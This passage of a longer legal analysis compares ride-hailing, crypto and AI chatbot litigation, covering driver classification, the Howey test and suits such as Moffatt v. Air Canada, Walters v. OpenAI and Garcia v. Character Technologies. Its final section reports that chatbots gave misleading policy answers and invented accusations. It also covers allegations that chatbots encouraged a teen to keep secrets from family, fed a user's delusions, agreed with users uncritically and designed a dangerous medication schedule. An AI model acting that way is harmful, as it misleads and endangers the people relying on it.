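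The same argument had already persuaded a hearing officer for California's labor commissioner, who ruled against a driver on the ground that Uber was in the technology business. Chen found that decision "plainly wrong" but did not entirely blame the officer, because Uber had a lawyer at the hearing and the driver did not.

Since the drivers did work for Uber, California law presumed that they were employees, and Uber had to prove otherwise. Courts mainly consider the company's right to control how people work, but they also weigh more than a dozen secondary factors. Drivers chose their own hours and supplied their own cars, as contractors often do. But Uber monitored them through passengers' ratings and could dismiss those with low scores. Lyft told its drivers to vacuum their cars weekly and greet passengers with a fist bump, and it could dismiss them for any reason.

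Chhabria wrote that the jury would be "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes". He suggested that drivers might need a new legal category, or that perhaps only those who worked long hours should count as employees. Both judges thought the test was outdated but applied it because only a legislature or a higher court could replace it. They accepted that the existing categories fit drivers badly, but they sent the cases to trial and did not exempt the companies.

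Neither case reached a jury. Lyft settled for $27 million, and the court gave final approval in 2017. Uber offered up to $100 million in 2016, but Chen rejected the settlement as inadequate. In 2018 an appeals court held that most of the drivers had to pursue their claims individually in private arbitration, as they had agreed to in their contracts. Uber then settled with the remaining drivers for $20 million. Uber's arbitration clause, which any employer could have used, therefore reduced its liability more than its claim to be a technology company did.

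### Changing the law as a business plan

Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) explains why a company might persist with a legal argument that judges dislike. A regulatory entrepreneur is a company that makes changing the law a significant part of its business plan. Ordinary companies lobby too, but a regulatory entrepreneur may be unable to stay in business unless the law changes.

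Pollman and Barry describe how companies such as Uber and Lyft operate in a legal gray area, or break the law, and try to grow "too big to ban" before officials act. The companies then mobilize their customers as a political force. This strategy works best for well-funded start-ups whose products many voters use and like, so a chemical company would struggle to rally the public this way.

Uber came close to announcing such a plan. In an April 2013 policy paper, its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, complained that rivals were using unlicensed drivers while regulations were ambiguous. He said that Uber would treat 30 days without enforcement against a competitor's drivers as tacit approval and start doing the same there. If a regulator held off enforcement for that long to study the new service, Uber would therefore begin offering it too. Fines of $20,000 were unlikely to deter a company that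 raised $258 million from investors that August.

In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app that showed customers the long waits Uber predicted under the limit, and the city backed down. In 2018 New York imposed a limit, along with minimum pay for drivers.

Cities elsewhere often lost the power to do this. Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks for drivers, and in May 2016 its voters upheld that policy even though Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later when the Texas legislature overrode local ride-hailing rules. The Texas law also treats drivers as independent contractors if the company meets certain conditions. By the end of 2017, most states had laws that limited or removed cities' authority over ride-hailing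 companies. AI companies have likewise sought federal law that would override state regulation.

The claim to be a technology company helped this strategy even though courts kept rejecting it. It made unlicensed operation look like a disagreement about definitions and gave sympathetic legislators a reason to write a separate law.

### What riders gained

The companies had a good argument that taxi rules protected taxi owners more than passengers. New York had fewer than 14,000 medallions, the permits needed to run a yellow taxi, and by 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million. A buyer would pay that much only because the city kept competitors out. The shortage left passengers with higher fares and long waits, especially outside Manhattan.

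Peter Cohen and colleagues estimated in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016) that UberX passengers received about $1.60 of value beyond the fare for each dollar they spent, or roughly $6.8 billion across the country in 2015. They used almost 50 million observations from four American cities. Because Uber's pricing formula rounded prices, nearly identical customers were sometimes shown different ones, and comparing how many accepted each price reveals how much people were willing to pay.

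The method is clever and the gain is large, but one of the researchers worked for Uber and the estimate excludes costs to anyone else. Evidence on road deaths conflicts. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that fatal accidents rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived in a city. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis, using Uber's own trip data, found that ride-hailing reduced traffic deaths by about 4%, largely because fewer people drove drunk.

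The benefits to riders are a much stronger reason to remove limits on the number of cars than to allow weaker insurance or treat drivers as contractors. An app can find the nearest car whether or not its driver has workers' compensation. But employee status would probably raise fares, and many drivers value choosing their hours.

### Proposition 22

In 2019 California's legislature sided with the drivers by passing Assembly Bill 5, which made a worker an employee unless the company could show that the worker was free from its control, did work outside its usual business, and ran an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition was very hard for Uber to meet once judges had decided that it sold rides. In October 2020 a state appeals court upheld an order barring Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as contractors.

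Less than two weeks later, voters passed Proposition 22 with 58.6% support. The measure makes app-based drivers contractors as long as they can choose their hours, refuse individual rides, and work for competitors. Gig companies spent $224 million on it, according to a CalMatters headline quoted in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*.

The measure gave drivers some benefits in return, including accident insurance, health subsidies for those who drive enough, and guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage. The guarantee covers only the time from accepting a ride to finishing it. A driver who spends 40 minutes of each hour that way is guaranteed 80% of the minimum wage for the hour, plus a mileage payment. Proposition 22 also says that a driver is not the company's "agent", which gives companies an argument against liability for crashes and assaults as well as wages.

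Drivers and a union challenged Proposition 22 because California's constitution gives the legislature "unlimited" power over workers' compensation. In *Castellanos v. State of California*, Liu (2024) wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that voters could legislate on the subject too. The court did not decide whether drivers resembled employees or whether Proposition 22 could restrict future legislation on workers' compensation. The measure requires a seven-eighths vote in each house for most amendments and another public vote to change the drivers' status.

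### Spain and Britain

In Europe, Uber's claim mattered because EU law generally prevents member countries from requiring a permit for an online service but lets them license transportation. In October 2014 a Barcelona taxi drivers' association, Elite Taxi, sued Uber over UberPop, which used unlicensed drivers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Elite Taxi* on December 20, 2017, that Uber provided a transportation service. The court reasoned that without Uber's app, the drivers would not have offered rides and most passengers would not have found them, and that Uber had decisive influence over the terms, including the maximum fare.

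The same court later classified Airbnb as an online service, because property owners could find guests without it and set their own prices. It did the same for a Romanian app that only connected passengers with licensed taxis. All three companies used similar technology, so the results depended on how much each controlled the underlying service. In Spain, the Uber ruling came long after the company had stopped offering UberPop. A Madrid judge had ordered Uber to stop in December 2014, eight months after UberPop launched in Barcelona.

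British law already had the intermediate category that Chhabria had imagined. A "worker" has less protection against dismissal than an employee, but has a right to the minimum wage and paid leave. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, brought claims in 2015 and won before an employment tribunal the next year. Uber appealed three times, arguing that it was merely a booking agent for drivers who contracted directly with passengers.

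The UK Supreme Court rejected Uber's last appeal on February 19, 2021. Leggatt (2021), in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others*, wrote that a company could not use its own contract to take away rights that Parliament created to protect workers from more powerful employers. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalized drivers who refused too many rides, used ratings to control how they worked, and kept them from building relationships with passengers. A hotel booking site differs from Uber because hotels set their own prices and compete for guests. The court also upheld the tribunal's finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged in to the app, within their licensed area, and willing to accept rides.

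Uber began treating its 70,000 British drivers as workers in March 2021 and set aside $600 million for past claims. But at first it paid the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a ride.

| Dispute | Began | Resolved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California licensing | October 2010 | September 2013 | Company permits, driver checks and $1 million of insurance |
| *O'Connor v. Uber* | 2013 | 2019 | $20 million settlement, drivers remain contractors |
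| *Cotter v. Lyft* | 2013 | 2017 | $27 million settlement, drivers remain contractors |
| *Elite Taxi* | October 2014 | December 2017 | EU countries may require transportation licenses |
| *Uber v. Aslam* | 2015 | February 2021 | Minimum wage and paid leave |

Courts in all three legal systems rejected the claim that Uber only supplied software, but most American state legislatures gave the companies much of what they wanted through separate licensing rules and limits on city regulation. California's legislature did not let the companies classify drivers as contractors, so they got that from the voters. Many lawmakers and voters may simply have wanted cheap rides, so these laws don't show that they thought ride-hailing was legally unique.

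### The position in 2026

The EU has moved in the opposite direction from Proposition 22. A 2024 directive requires member countries to presume that people working through an app are employees if the facts show that the company controls them, unless the company proves otherwise. Countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

Britain's Supreme Court held in July 2025 that ride-hailing operators outside London do not have to contract with passengers themselves. In January 2026 Uber switched to contracts between drivers and passengers outside London, which also reduced the tax due on fares. Its drivers kept their status as workers.

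California let ride-hailing drivers unionize from January 2026 without making them employees. A companion law cut the insurance the companies must carry for injuries caused by uninsured or underinsured motorists from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. A passenger badly hurt by such a motorist may now bear much more of the cost.

Thousands of passengers have also sued Uber over sexual assaults by drivers. In February 2026, a jury in Phoenix reached the first verdict in the federal cases. It found that Uber had not been negligent and that its app was not defective, but that the driver had acted as Uber's agent, and it awarded the passenger $8.5 million. Uber said it would appeal.

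## Crypto-assets and the claim that securities law did not fit

Crypto companies, like Uber, had much at stake in how the law classified what they offered. A crypto-asset, or token, is an entry on a blockchain, a database that many computers jointly maintain to record who owns what. Start-ups have raised billions of dollars by selling tokens. Securities are a legal category that includes stocks and bonds. If a token sale counts as a sale of securities, the seller must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information about its finances and risks, unless an exemption applies. Platforms where people trade securities must register too.

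Whether a token counts as a security also affects who bears the loss when its price collapses. Someone who buys a security that should have been registered but wasn't can generally sue the seller within a year for a refund with interest, without proving fraud or carelessness. If the token isn't a security, the buyer usually has to show that somebody lied or broke a contract.

### Orange groves and storage tokens

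The test for such cases comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *S. E. C. v. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of its Florida citrus groves, many of them to guests at its resort hotel. A sister company offered to tend the trees, sell the pooled fruit and pay each owner a share of the profits, which salespeople said had reached 20% in one season. The Court held that the buyers were getting an "investment contract", even though on paper they were getting land and a maintenance contract. Congress had listed investment contracts as a kind of security in the Securities Act of 1933 but had not defined them. Under the Court's test, an investment contract exists where people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

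Suppose a start-up sells ten million tokens at $1 each to pay for building a file storage network. It says that customers will pay for storage in tokens, that it will never issue more of them, and that it will try to get them listed on trading platforms.

The buyers have invested money, and paying in another crypto-asset would also have counted. In 2013, a Texas federal judge held that bitcoin counts as money for this purpose, in a case against the operator of a bitcoin Ponzi scheme. There is a common enterprise because the start-up pools the payments and spends them on one network, so the tokens rise or fall in value together.

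The fixed supply and the promised listing give buyers a reason to expect profits, but someone who buys ten tokens to store family photographs is a customer rather than an investor. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 1975, when it held that people who had bought shares in a housing cooperative to live there had not bought securities. Finally, the profits depend on other people's efforts, because there is no network until the start-up's engineers build it. The 1946 opinion requires profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts have generally required only that the promoter do the work that matters most.

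The sale would probably fail the test if the network already worked and the start-up sold tokens at a fixed price to customers who couldn't resell them. Bitcoin also fails the test, because no company is promising to do anything for the people who own it.

An investment contract consists of the whole scheme, including the seller's promises, so a token by itself isn't one, just as an orange tree isn't. This makes it hard to decide whether the first buyer is also selling an investment contract when he or she resells the token on a trading platform to a stranger who has never dealt with the start-up.

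### Three arguments from the industry

Crypto companies argued that tokens were a new kind of asset that the test did not fit. A shareholder has a claim on a company's profits, but the owner of a token often has no such claim and no contract with the issuer. Coinbase, the largest American trading platform, argued that a resale on its platform couldn't be an investment contract because the issuer owed the new buyer nothing.

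Crypto companies also argued that they had no fair notice. The Constitution requires laws to be clear about what conduct is illegal, and the SEC had sent mixed signals. In 2018 a senior official, William Hinman, said that a token might stop being a security once its network no longer depended on a central group, but the commission never made that a rule. In April 2021 the SEC allowed Coinbase, a crypto exchange, to sell its own shares to the public. The next month the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the agency. In 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange.

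The third argument was that Congress should decide. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it settles a matter of vast economic and political significance. Companies could make this argument without opposing regulation, but if courts had accepted it, the SEC would have had to leave the industry alone until Congress passed a law.

The justices anticipated some of this in their 1946 opinion. They called their test "a flexible rather than a static principle" and said that an honest mistake about the law did not excuse a failure to register. Courts have since applied the test to investments in chinchillas, earthworms and pay phones. In the pay phone case, the Department of Justice reminded the Supreme Court that Congress had defined securities broadly enough to cover virtually anything sold as an investment.

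### What the judges said

The SEC first set out its position on token sales in a July 2017 report, after a theft from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on software. Investors had bought the DAO's tokens in 2016 with ether, a crypto-asset, then worth about $150 million in total. A hacker took about a third of it, and most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the blockchain to return the money. The report concluded that the tokens were securities. Their owners could vote on investments, but only on proposals approved by people the founders had chosen. The SEC did not sue anyone, but it told the industry that the old test applied.

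Two months later the messaging company Kik sold tokens called Kin to the public, as part of an offering that raised nearly $100 million. Kik excluded Canadians because Ontario's regulator had told it that Kin would be a security there. When the SEC sued, Kik argued that people would buy Kin to spend in its app and that the term "investment contract" was unconstitutionally vague. In September 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled against Kik. He found that Kin would be worthless without the digital economy that Kik had promised to build. He also found that the *Howey* test was clear enough and that the government did not have to warn each industry separately.

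Telegram, another messaging company, had raised $1.7 billion in 2018 from wealthy investors, who would receive tokens called Grams when its blockchain was ready. It argued that the original sale was exempt as a private offering and that the Grams would be a currency. Judge Kevin Castel saw the sale and the later delivery of Grams as one scheme to distribute securities to the public, because the investors had bought at a discount and planned to resell. He blocked the delivery in March 2020.

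Until 2023 the SEC won nearly all its major crypto cases, according to the legal publisher CCH (2023). Then Judge Analisa Torres ruled partly for and partly against Ripple, which had been selling the token XRP since 2013. She held that Ripple had broken the law by selling $728 million of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts, but that its sales on trading platforms were not investment contracts. Buyers on the platforms couldn't tell whether they were paying Ripple or another seller, and most of them "did not invest their money in Ripple at all", she wrote in a passage quoted by Fortune (2023).

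Ripple won that half of the case because Torres applied the 1946 test and found one element missing, not because it showed that tokens were new. Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* explains that she rejected the fair notice defense because *Howey* and later decisions had given adequate notice. Awkwardly, her distinction protects hedge funds but not ordinary people, who are less able to investigate a token for themselves. Two weeks later Jed Rakoff, a judge of the same court, refused to follow it in a case against Terraform, whose tokens had lost about $40 billion in value in 2022. Neither ruling bound other judges.

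At the start of her opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*, Failla (2024) accepted that the word "crypto" might suggest "a paradigm shift", but held that the transactions fell "comfortably within the framework" that courts had used for nearly eighty years. Blockworks' *Court largely rules against Coinbase’s dismissal efforts in SEC case* reports that resales on a platform were not "categorically excluded", because an issuer's public promises attract buyers there too. Failla also rejected the fair notice defense, and held that the crypto industry was not important enough to the national economy for the major questions argument to succeed.

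Coinbase did win dismissal of one claim, about an app in which customers hold their own tokens. Judge Failla ruled before trial and had to assume that the SEC's factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Coinbase had broken the law.

| Defendant | Ruling | What the defendant paid |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Judge blocked delivery of the tokens, March 2020 | $1.2 billion returned to investors, $18.5 million penalty |
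| Kik | Unregistered sale of securities, September 2020 | $5 million penalty |
| Ripple | Institutional sales unlawful, platform sales lawful, July 2023 | $125 million penalty |
| Coinbase | Most claims could proceed, March 2024 | Nothing, because the SEC dropped the case |

Companies could often afford to lose. Kik's penalty was about 5% of what it had raised. Ripple's was 17% of its unlawful sales and far less than the nearly $2 billion the SEC had requested. Telegram's investors recovered about 70% of their money.

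Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 125 SEC crypto actions during Gensler's term, from 2021 to the end of 2024, with about $6 billion in monetary sanctions. About three-quarters of that sum came from a single settlement with Terraform, which was bankrupt and had agreed to pay other creditors first. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the SEC collected.

### Regulation by enforcement

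The industry calls this period "regulation by enforcement". The SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, also uses the phrase in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, a statement from August 2026. He accuses his predecessors of forcing a "novel asset class" into rules that often dated from the 1930s, and of making "disingenuous offers" to let companies register.

The SEC's record supports part of this complaint. The SEC did not propose its first rules for token sales until 2026, after what Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New "Regulation Crypto Assets"* describes as nearly a decade of informal guidance and enforcement. Coinbase petitioned the agency for rules in 2022, and the SEC refused in 2023. In January 2025, a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal, but declined to order it to write rules.

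Registering would also have required Coinbase to rebuild its business. A traditional stock exchange deals with brokers rather than the public and leaves other firms to hold assets and settle trades. Coinbase dealt with the public, held customers' assets and settled their trades itself. The separation exists to protect customers, so a rule requiring it can fit a company badly because the company is doing what the rule was meant to prevent. When the crypto exchange FTX failed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, much of it lent to a trading firm that FTX's founder owned.

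The opposing view is that the SEC was applying a flexible standard to people who disliked the result. This is convincing for start-ups that raised money by promising to build something. Kik, for example, sold its tokens after the DAO report and after a warning from a Canadian regulator. The view is less convincing for resales on trading platforms, where Judges Torres and Rakoff reached different conclusions within three weeks of each other. Judges often disagree about how a known test applies, so this split doesn't amount to a lack of fair notice, but clearer rules would have been useful. Even if the SEC was right that the law applied, it may have been wrong not to adapt its registration requirements.

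### Fairshake and the change at the SEC

By the time Failla ruled, the industry was also spending heavily on elections. Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were the main funders of Fairshake, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat. Its advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, so voters weren't choosing between theories of securities law. AI companies have since funded campaign groups on the same model.

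The SEC changed course after President Trump took office in January 2025. On February 27 it permanently dropped its case against Coinbase, telling the court that the dismissal reflected its plans to reform crypto policy and not any view of the merits. Coinbase escaped liability for conduct that a judge had found plausibly illegal, and no appeals court ruled on its arguments. The SEC later dropped cases against Binance, Kraken and other companies. In August 2025, Ripple and the SEC abandoned their appeals, leaving the $125 million penalty in place.

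It is hard to say how much Fairshake's spending contributed to this. Fairshake did not spend on the presidential race, which determined who would run the SEC, although crypto executives gave to Trump separately and his family has its own crypto businesses. Fairshake's influence is easier to see in Congress, where members of both parties had seen Brown lose after Fairshake spent against him.

In July 2025 Congress passed the Genius Act to regulate stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of stablecoins. If an issuer goes bankrupt, its customers have first claim on those assets. Under the law, stablecoins from licensed issuers are not securities. The industry got a separate category, as Uber had in California, but with duties that protect customers better than a lawsuit against an insolvent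 company would.

### The Clarity Act stalls

The industry's larger goal is the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025. It would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Under the bill, a token could move from the SEC's jurisdiction to the CFTC's once its blockchain qualified as "mature". Critics say the industry wants the CFTC in charge because it would be less strict, but crypto executives deny this.

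NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) quotes Ryan VanGrack, a Coinbase executive, calling it "an abomination" that tens of millions of Americans own products without clear oversight. The statement is accurate, but Coinbase had spent two years contesting the oversight the SEC tried to impose.

On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the CLARITY Act, short of the 60 votes needed. Four Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a supporter, says the bill closes a loophole for tokens that Democrats had raised. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027,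 supporters will have to start again.

They will probably have less leverage. Crypto groups spent more than $170 million on the 2026 midterm elections, including $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown won anyway (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Fairshake says it backed the winner in about 92% of its races, but White finds that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost.

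The industry has therefore done much better in politics than in court, but most of its gains depend on who runs the SEC. Atkins wants Congress to pass the Clarity Act so that a "future rogue regulator" can't undo his work.

In the meantime, the SEC is using its existing powers to grant exemptions. On August 18, 2026, it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would let a start-up sell tokens without registering, up to $5 million over four years or, with more disclosure, up to $75 million a year. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) notes that the proposal would also override some state securities laws. This matters because states can act when the SEC does not. Oregon, for example, sued Coinbase under state securities law in April 2025, seven weeks after the federal case ended.

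The proposal keeps the *Howey* test. A token sale would still be an investment contract if the seller promised to do the work that would make buyers a profit. It would stop being one once the seller certified that it had finished or stopped that work and met certain other conditions. The storage start-up's $10 million sale could qualify for the larger exemption. Its buyers could still sue if the company lied to them, but they could no longer get their money back simply because it had not registered.

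## AI chatbots and agents in court

Defendants in AI cases can argue that the machine made the decision itself, which railroads, Uber and Coinbase never could. Nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and the company often can't explain afterward why the model produced it. If courts excused companies for these reasons, people who relied on a harmful answer would have nobody to sue.

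### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveler could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the flights there and back, applied six days after the death, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon.

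In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, without a lawyer. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though Air Canada had not described it that way. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

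The rest of the decision applies ordinary negligence law. A business that carelessly gives a customer inaccurate information is liable if the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

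The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on a contract term without producing the contract. A better-prepared airline might have won on the contract, but probably not by blaming the chatbot, because an airline is also responsible when a human employee gives a customer the wrong rule.

### A libel that nobody believed

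Existing law can also favor the AI company. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. The summary falsely described it as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, in what appears to be the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

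Wilson Sonsini (2025), a law firm that represented OpenAI, acknowledges that the Georgia court refused to dismiss the case at the start. But on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide.

Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI mainly on the ground that a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) notes that she asked what a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have concluded. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that OpenAI warned users about inaccurate answers and that the journalist admitted he had not believed the one about Walters. Cason also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault.

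A newspaper could also have defended itself by showing that its only reader knew a story was false. The outcome might have been different if a bank manager had believed the summary and refused Walters a loan. The court's reliance on warnings is more troubling, because a company can attach a general disclaimer to every answer while encouraging people to use the product for research. If such a disclaimer always defeated a claim, AI companies would be nearly immune from defamation suits. Cason did not need to adopt that rule, because the journalist had not been fooled.

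### What the *Garcia* order decided

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. On May 21, 2025, federal judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss, taking Garcia's factual allegations as true.

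The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. The law generally doesn't require anyone to prevent another person's suicide. Hospitals that take custody of a patient are an exception, but Conway found no authority for extending it to an app. She relied instead on a general rule from a 1992 Florida case against an electric company, which says that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers. Conway held that releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

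Garcia also claimed strict liability, which requires a defective product. The defendants called Character.AI a service. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in suits that blamed deaths or violence on video games and Dungeons & Dragons. But in 2022 a Florida court held that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff, whom a Lyft driver had hit, alleged that the app had distracted the driver, so the complaint was about how the app worked and not about any ideas in it.

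Conway drew the same distinction. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app", such as the content of a conversation. Garcia could therefore pursue strict liability claims over the app's failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, its characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to block indecent material.

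Summaries of the order often lose the distinction between the app's design and what its characters write. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reports that an AI chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its outputs are not protected speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* more accurately limits the ruling to defects in the app's design. The distinction will be hard to apply at trial because a character's human mannerisms consist largely of what it writes. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a company could attribute almost any harmful conversation to design defects, or almost none.

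The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway let the company assert its users' rights, much as courts once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state had barred from buying beer. But she thought the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were speech. They had compared the characters with those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but in her view they had not shown that both express ideas in the same way. She left the question open, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

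FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary from a free speech group, calls this analysis cursory and points out that courts have blocked similar suits against other media for decades. The criticism is partly fair, because Conway accepted that listeners have their own rights but then asked whether a human had made an expressive choice, which matters less if the right belongs to the listener. But the defendants wanted her to dismiss the entire case based on an analogy, before anyone had produced evidence about how the system worked.

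Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The other claims survived, including those against Google. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology for the app and had known about its dangers. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app, a defense that any supplier might use.

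In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal before trial. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review her reasoning in this case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that her order letting the suit proceed would lead lawyers to file more such cases, but warned that early victories might give them false hope.

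### The California cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded in November that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that its answers had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

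More suits followed, and on February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco grouped twelve of the suits, including *Raine*, to be handled together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight, five of which concern deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs blame design choices such as a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, and a tendency to agree with the user.

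Their lawyers claimed novelty when it helped them. In a filing collected with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they said they were applying traditional product liability concepts. But they also argued that one judge should handle the cases because chatbot litigation was "a newly emerging mass tort" with few appellate decisions. OpenAI supported the request. Adam's father opposed it, as did the bank suing over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself.

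Murphy granted the request and paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. The pause covered OpenAI's challenges to the complaints, so he did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. The pause also delayed the Raines' case, although courts pause and combine suits over drugs and car parts in the same way.

In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Kuhl's ruling in the Los Angeles social media cases gives the company some California authority for that label. Winning the argument that ChatGPT is a service would make the plaintiffs' cases harder to prove but would not end them, as the negligence verdict in the social media cases shows.

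The novelty argument is stronger when it concerns proof of a design defect, which often requires plaintiffs to describe a safer design that the manufacturer could have used. With ordinary software, an expert can point to the instruction that caused the problem. The National Law Review notes that no specific programming corresponds to a specific chatbot answer, and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how opaque these systems are even to their developers. This makes it difficult to argue that the model should have chosen different words. It matters much less if the safer design is an age check or a feature that ends conversations about self-harm, because a jury can judge those without understanding the model. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines also rely on a test of whether a product was as safe as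 an ordinary customer would expect.

The estate of Suzanne Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued separately in federal court, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to pause the case during the state proceedings. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because he doubted that the state cases would resolve everything in the federal one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

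The same day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May. His former girlfriend had sued the week before, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). A temporary order doesn't establish liability, but it shows that a court can act within days without a law written for chatbots.

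*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, private plaintiffs filed five complaints against OpenAI and eight state attorneys general also sued it. That month Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three new cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. They argue that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license. Like the regulators who compared Uber with a limousine dispatcher, they want the court to look at the job being done, not the technology.

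### Blaming the machine and other defenses

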